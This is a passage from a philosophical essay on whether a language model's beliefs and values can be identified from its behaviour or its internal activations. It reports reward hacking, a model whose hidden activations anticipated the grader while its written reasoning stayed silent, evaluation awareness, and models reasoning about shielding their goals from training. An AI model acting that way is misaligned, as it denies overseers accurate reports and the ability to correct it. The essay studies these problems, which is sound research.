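None of these results identifies an agent's values from its behaviour alone. Richens and colleagues infer a world model from behaviour, but they must already know the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the goal, but only if the world model is already known.

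Giving the agent a goal solves this problem only if the agent adopts it, and good performance doesn't prove that it has. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, discuss an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers train it by rewarding answers they judge correct. An honest agent would report what it believes, but another agent might report whatever the developers would judge correct. As long as the developers' judgements are right, both agents give the same answers, and both may have the same accurate model of the weather. But if a wind gauge jams at zero on a windy day and only the agents realise it, the honest one will report wind and the other will report none.

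Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Deliberately jamming the gauge might not let the developers tell the two agents apart, because an agent that wanted them to judge its answers correct would also report the wind if it realised that they knew about the jam.

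## When evidence from inside the system must decide

The two weather agents could give identical answers for years, one because it wants to report the weather and the other because it wants its developers' approval. This looks like a real difference. If beliefs and values are internal states, the difference lies in what happens inside each agent before it answers, and behaviour is only evidence of it.

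### The case for looking inside

People credit a system with beliefs partly to explain why it succeeds. A language model would predict text about Paris or penguins much better if something inside it kept track of which sentences are true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a model could track truth even though training rewarded it only for predicting the next word, because what training rewards is different from how a system earns the reward. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, not those with truer beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things.

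A researcher can find out whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to decide what to write. If the model doesn't do this, something else explains its success, even if its choices satisfy every axiom.

Herrmann and Levinstein add that language models reverse the usual position of someone who studies minds. With people, behaviour is plentiful and the brain is hard to read. A language model can't collect the dollar it wins in a bet, and may not want one, but a researcher can read all its activations, change any of them, and rerun it from exactly the same starting point. Researchers still have this advantage, but the remarks about behaviour are out of date. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, coding agents now break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails, which gives an observer far more to interpret.

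Behaviour can also suggest a difference in values where there may be none. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who saw only how each handled questions about dangerous viruses might conclude that they had different values.

### Four criteria for a belief

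Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On questions the model should be able to answer, the representation mostly marks true sentences as true. | Other properties, such as being accepted by scientists, coincide with truth on any usable test set. |
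| Coherence | Rewording a sentence doesn't change the result, and the results for a sentence, its negation and its combinations with others fit together. | "Most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this is true". |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and job candidates. | The model might represent something other than truth in the same way everywhere. |
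| Use | The model draws on the representation when it decides what to write. | What a change of belief should do to the output depends on what the model is trying to achieve. |

The accuracy criterion resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein reject Lewis's standard of reasonableness for practical reasons, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the good text on the internet.

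Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments show why accuracy is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using only a model's activations. The probes did well, but they were tested on sentences like "Penguins can fly" and not on negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this.

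Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports their finding that models track truth along two directions, each a particular weighted combination of activations. One direction is general, while the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Suppose every true sentence scores 1 on the general direction, but on the other direction a true sentence scores 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot separate the two directions, and might give them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. It would then score a true affirmative sentence at 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, but it would score the true sentence "Penguins cannot fly" at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and classify it as false.

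This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find beliefs inside a model, because the general direction also works for new topics. But it counts against the simplest form of uniformity, and Friedman and Duede see no consensus that language models have beliefs.

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change the representation and see what happens. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, shifted its activations towards the "true" or "false" side, and measured the probabilities it gave to the answers "True" and "False". Friedman and Duede report that interventions of this kind can change whether a model treats a statement as true. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation to answer questions about truth.

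A belief should also affect what a model does when nobody asks about it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending the newspaper. A more thorough test would also push the activations equally far in a random direction, to check that the recommendation didn't change just because the model was disrupted.

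In harder cases, the researcher may not know how a belief should affect the model's behavior. A model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive both do better with true beliefs, but they use them differently. She therefore needs some idea of the model's goals before she can test whether it uses a belief, just as an observer of its choices does.

A model can also have a belief and fail to use it when it matters. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would cause from letting that knowledge constrain the action. A model may be able to explain in the abstract how companies respond to a security incident, yet give that knowledge little weight after a long effort to get around an obstacle. Its representation of the consequences could then be accurate in every test and still have little effect on what it does.

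### From representations to action

Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into whether the models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the main conditions philosophers place on representation. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support ordinary patterns of reasoning and share the structure of what they represent. Training also selected these states for their usefulness.

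Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. From its activations, probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. This alone didn't show that the model represented the board, because the activations might have contained only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from it. So the researchers edited the activations for particular squares. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

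The Othello-GPT experiment comes close to changing a belief and watching the choice change. But other researchers have found that the model also relies on many separate rules of thumb. And since Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves, the experiment shows nothing about values.

Work by Adam Shai and colleagues is closer to the credences of decision theory. They trained models on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. For example, a machine might switch unseen between two modes, each of which prints certain letters more often. After each letter, an ideal observer would update her credence in each mode. Shai and colleagues found that the models' activations encode these credences in an orderly geometric arrangement. The activations also contain information about the future that isn't needed for the next prediction. This shows that a network can represent degrees of belief without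 being trained to report them, at least in a very simple world.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes between a prompt and its output. They found that the model combines separately stored facts to answer a question, and that the same core features represent a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate machinery for each language only at the end. These findings support the idea that a model can represent what a sentence means as well as how it is worded, and having a belief requires representing meaning.

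Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about dispositions to act. Coding agents pursue goals over many steps, but users set those goals, and most agents start each session without memories. Training may also produce only shallow tendencies that shift with the prompt. A model that says different things to different users may have no stable beliefs, or it may have stable beliefs and a stable desire to please. Internal evidence could help distinguish these explanations. If the model's representation of truth stayed the same while its answers changed to suit each user, the second explanation would be much more likely.

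### What would close each gap

Jeffrey's theory leaves open whether the research agent thinks its project is more likely to grow or to shrink. To remedy this, Joyce added a ranking of events by likelihood, which a researcher could look for in the agent's activations. The researcher could first train a probe on coin tosses and other matters about which the agent is neutral, because its preferences already determine its credences there. If the probe then indicated a higher credence in shrinkage than in growth, she could reject the interpretation on which the agent expects growth.

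This method trains the probe only on neutral matters, so the probe may respond to how much the agent wants an event as well as how likely the agent thinks it is. The researcher should therefore also test the probe on events that the agent cares about and whose chances it knows. For example, she could tell the agent that its project will grow if a die lands on six. If the probe shows a credence near 1/6 both in this case and when a six would make the project shrink, it is probably measuring likelihood.

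Looking inside the system would help with state-dependent utility if the system encodes probability and value separately. The relief agent gives up two southern water tanks for one northern tank, either because it thinks a storm in the north is twice as likely or because it cares twice as much about the north. A researcher who found the activations that carry its forecast could replace them with activations copied from a prompt in which a fair coin decides where the storm will hit. If the agent then traded tanks one for one, its forecast would explain the original trades, whereas if it still traded two for one, the explanation would be its values.

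If the researcher finds every copy of the forecast, this is more reliable than telling the agent to assume even odds, because the agent might combine those odds with its own forecast. She might instead find no separate forecast, only a rule that counts northern tanks double. Then neither interpretation would describe how the agent chooses. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states should conclude that the agent has no credence about the storm, no matter how well one fits its trades.

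When an agent chooses badly, the researcher needs to find both its goal and the source of its error. The relief agent sends tanks to the wrong place when the storm will hit the south but the message mentions the north first. Suppose one component responds to where the storm will hit and another to which region the message mentions first. If the agent sends the tanks to the right place after the researcher switches off the second component, she knows that word order caused the error. It is then hard to believe that the agent wants to do exactly what it does.

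She still has to decide whether the word-order component is a bias or an odd preference for regions mentioned first. An agent usually pursues a goal by more than one means, so she could let the agent choose how its messages are written. If it never uses that choice to get the north mentioned first, "bias" is the better description. As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, but the one needed here is modest.

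The remaining problem is how to tell apart agents like the two weather agents, whose different goals lead to the same action. Recent models provide evidence about such cases.

### Why a model does what it does

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning* describes a case from the card in which Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into text, and the text included guesses about what the automated grader would check. The model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering, did not mention these guesses. An observer who read only the reasoning and the answer would have missed a likely motive.

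*Reward Hacking*, a summary of the same system card, reports that probes for emotions picked up internal signs of negative emotion before some cases in which the model found a way to get credit without doing the task properly. In one example, researchers asked it to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The timing suggests that something like desperation contributed to the cheating, but the difficulty of the task might have caused both the signs of emotion and the cheating. Researchers could separate these explanations by reducing the activity that the probe detects and counting how often the model still cheats.

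Evidence from training can help too. According to the same summary, cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour during the later stages of training. At least some of the changes came from specific training data that had reinforced similar behaviour.

Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states represented a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means there is no sign of the state. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the state has no connection with anything the model does, and scores of 6 or more mean that the evidence links the state to a particular choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared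 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This scale resembles the use criterion because it separates having a belief from acting on it. But a judge's opinion that a state influenced a choice is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the state. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much these beliefs change the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual, or might try something it regards as harmless in a test. The obvious way to find out is to suppress the belief and repeat the same audits, though this might affect other things as well.

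### Does written reasoning report the real cause?

Written reasoning often seems to show directly which beliefs and values led to a choice, because it can contain both a belief and a goal. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports evidence that models sometimes consider how their current behaviour will affect later versions of the model, which they in some cases describe as future versions of themselves. Such a model might be protecting goals it thinks its developers want it to have, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those.

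Choices alone would reveal little about whose goals a model is protecting, because a model that protects its developers' goals and one that protects its own will act the same way as long as those goals coincide. If the model's written reasoning mentioned later versions, a researcher would at least know which question to investigate.

Even then, the text can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model in training believes that one answer is right but expects training to reward a second answer. It writes that giving the second answer would prevent training from making it less honest. It then seems to dismiss this idea, but gives the second answer anyway.

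At least three explanations fit this behaviour. The model may have acted on the idea despite dismissing it in words, it may simply have wanted the reward, or it may have come to doubt its own answer. The text lets us consider the first explanation, but doesn't show that it is correct.

A model reads its earlier words as it produces the next ones, so reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. A researcher could test whether the passage about honesty had this effect by restarting the model many times from the point just before it, sometimes leaving the passage in and sometimes replacing it with neutral text. If the model gave the expected answer 80% of the time with the passage and 30% without it, the passage would clearly matter. If the figures were 80% and 78%, she would have to look for another explanation of the answer.

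A small difference wouldn't rule out the motive, because the model could have the same thought without writing it down, as Mythos Preview apparently did. To rule out the motive, she would also have to find and suppress the internal state that represents the effects of training.

Sometimes a model writes out a lot of reasoning and its beliefs are still unclear. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned so elaborately about what training or tests would reward that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was being tested. A model might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience. Its compliance would then reflect a false belief about the test rather than a wish to cause harm.

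### Does internal evidence depend on behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that current methods for studying a model's internal states cannot identify beliefs without much more attention to behaviour. Their best example is the difference between *believing* something and *accepting* it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. An engineer may design a bridge on the assumption that every lorry will be fully loaded, though she believes most will be half empty.

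An accepted claim can influence what a model writes, fit with the model's other claims and appear across many subjects. It could therefore do well on all the criteria except perhaps accuracy, and a probe might not distinguish it from a belief. Friedman and Duede say that the difference appears only across contexts. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when practical stakes change, whereas what an agent accepts depends on what it is doing. For example, the engineer would drop her assumption if someone asked her to forecast tomorrow's traffic.

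The distinction matters for language models, which readily adopt the assumptions in a prompt. If a researcher tells the relief agent to suppose that a storm is equally likely in the north and the south, a probe may detect even odds. She would then need to change the task or the stakes to find out whether the agent believes those odds.

Friedman and Duede compare the situation with research on electric fish, which use electric fields to navigate and find food. Scientists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. They learned what to look for by observing behaviour, but they had to look inside the fish to find the mechanism. The example therefore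 supports combining the two kinds of evidence at least as much as it supports giving priority to behaviour.

Friedman and Duede also think that many practical questions can be answered without deciding whether a model has beliefs. They describe an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their opinions, for example on banning single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether to use disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. A developer can treat this result as a reason to limit long conversations, whatever the models believed. But to know whether the arguments persuaded a model or it was only going along with them, she has to distinguish belief from acceptance.

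Friedman and Duede's argument is about how to identify beliefs. They don't make the more radical claim that an internal state counts as a belief only because of its role in behaviour. Even so, the use criterion treats a representation's effect on output as part of what makes it a belief, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief and desire includes dispositions to act, so internal evidence might be circular.

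Evidence from inside the system can be circular. If a researcher trains a probe to predict a model's choices and then cites its success as proof that values cause those choices, she has learned nothing new. The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on the assistant's choices was more informative because it also partly predicted the choices of an evil persona. A researcher can avoid circularity by identifying a representation in cases where its meaning is fairly clear, then using it in cases where the choices are ambiguous. She still relies on behaviour, but not on the choices she is trying to explain.

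Changing an agent's activations also gives an interpreter evidence that Lewis's interpreter did not have. Lewis's rival interpretations agree about everything the agent would do after any course of experience, but they may disagree about what it would do after an edit to its activations, because such an edit is not an experience.

Take the agent that is writing a medical report. Finishing the report has utility 7 whether the agent cares about patients or only wants to finish. On the caring interpretation, a new drug has utility 17, an unread report has utility 6, and a report that researchers read but don't use has utility 7. Suppose a researcher has studied other conversations and found a representation of benefits to patients that affects the agent's choices there. She offers the agent a reward that raises the utility of stopping early to 6.8, and it still finishes. Then she suppresses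 the representation, so that a drug is worth no more to the agent than a report that researchers read but don't use. If it cares about patients, the utility of finishing falls to

(0.30 × 6 + 0.27 × 7 + 0.03 × 7) / 0.6 = 6.5,

and it stops early. If it only wants to finish, the utility remains 7 and it carries on.

This also answers Elliott's worry that an interpreter who identified credences and utilities separately could still swap one world with another. If, in thousands of other conversations, the same representation responds to talk of patients recovering, it would be perverse to interpret it here as a desire that nobody open the report.

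An interpretationist such as Goldstein or Lederman could accept the result of this experiment and deny that it reveals what the agent wants. The edited system is not quite the same agent, and on their view the original agent's desires depend on the best interpretation of what it does. Someone who thinks desires help cause behaviour will find the experiment much more persuasive, because it tests whether concern for patients helped cause the agent's behaviour.
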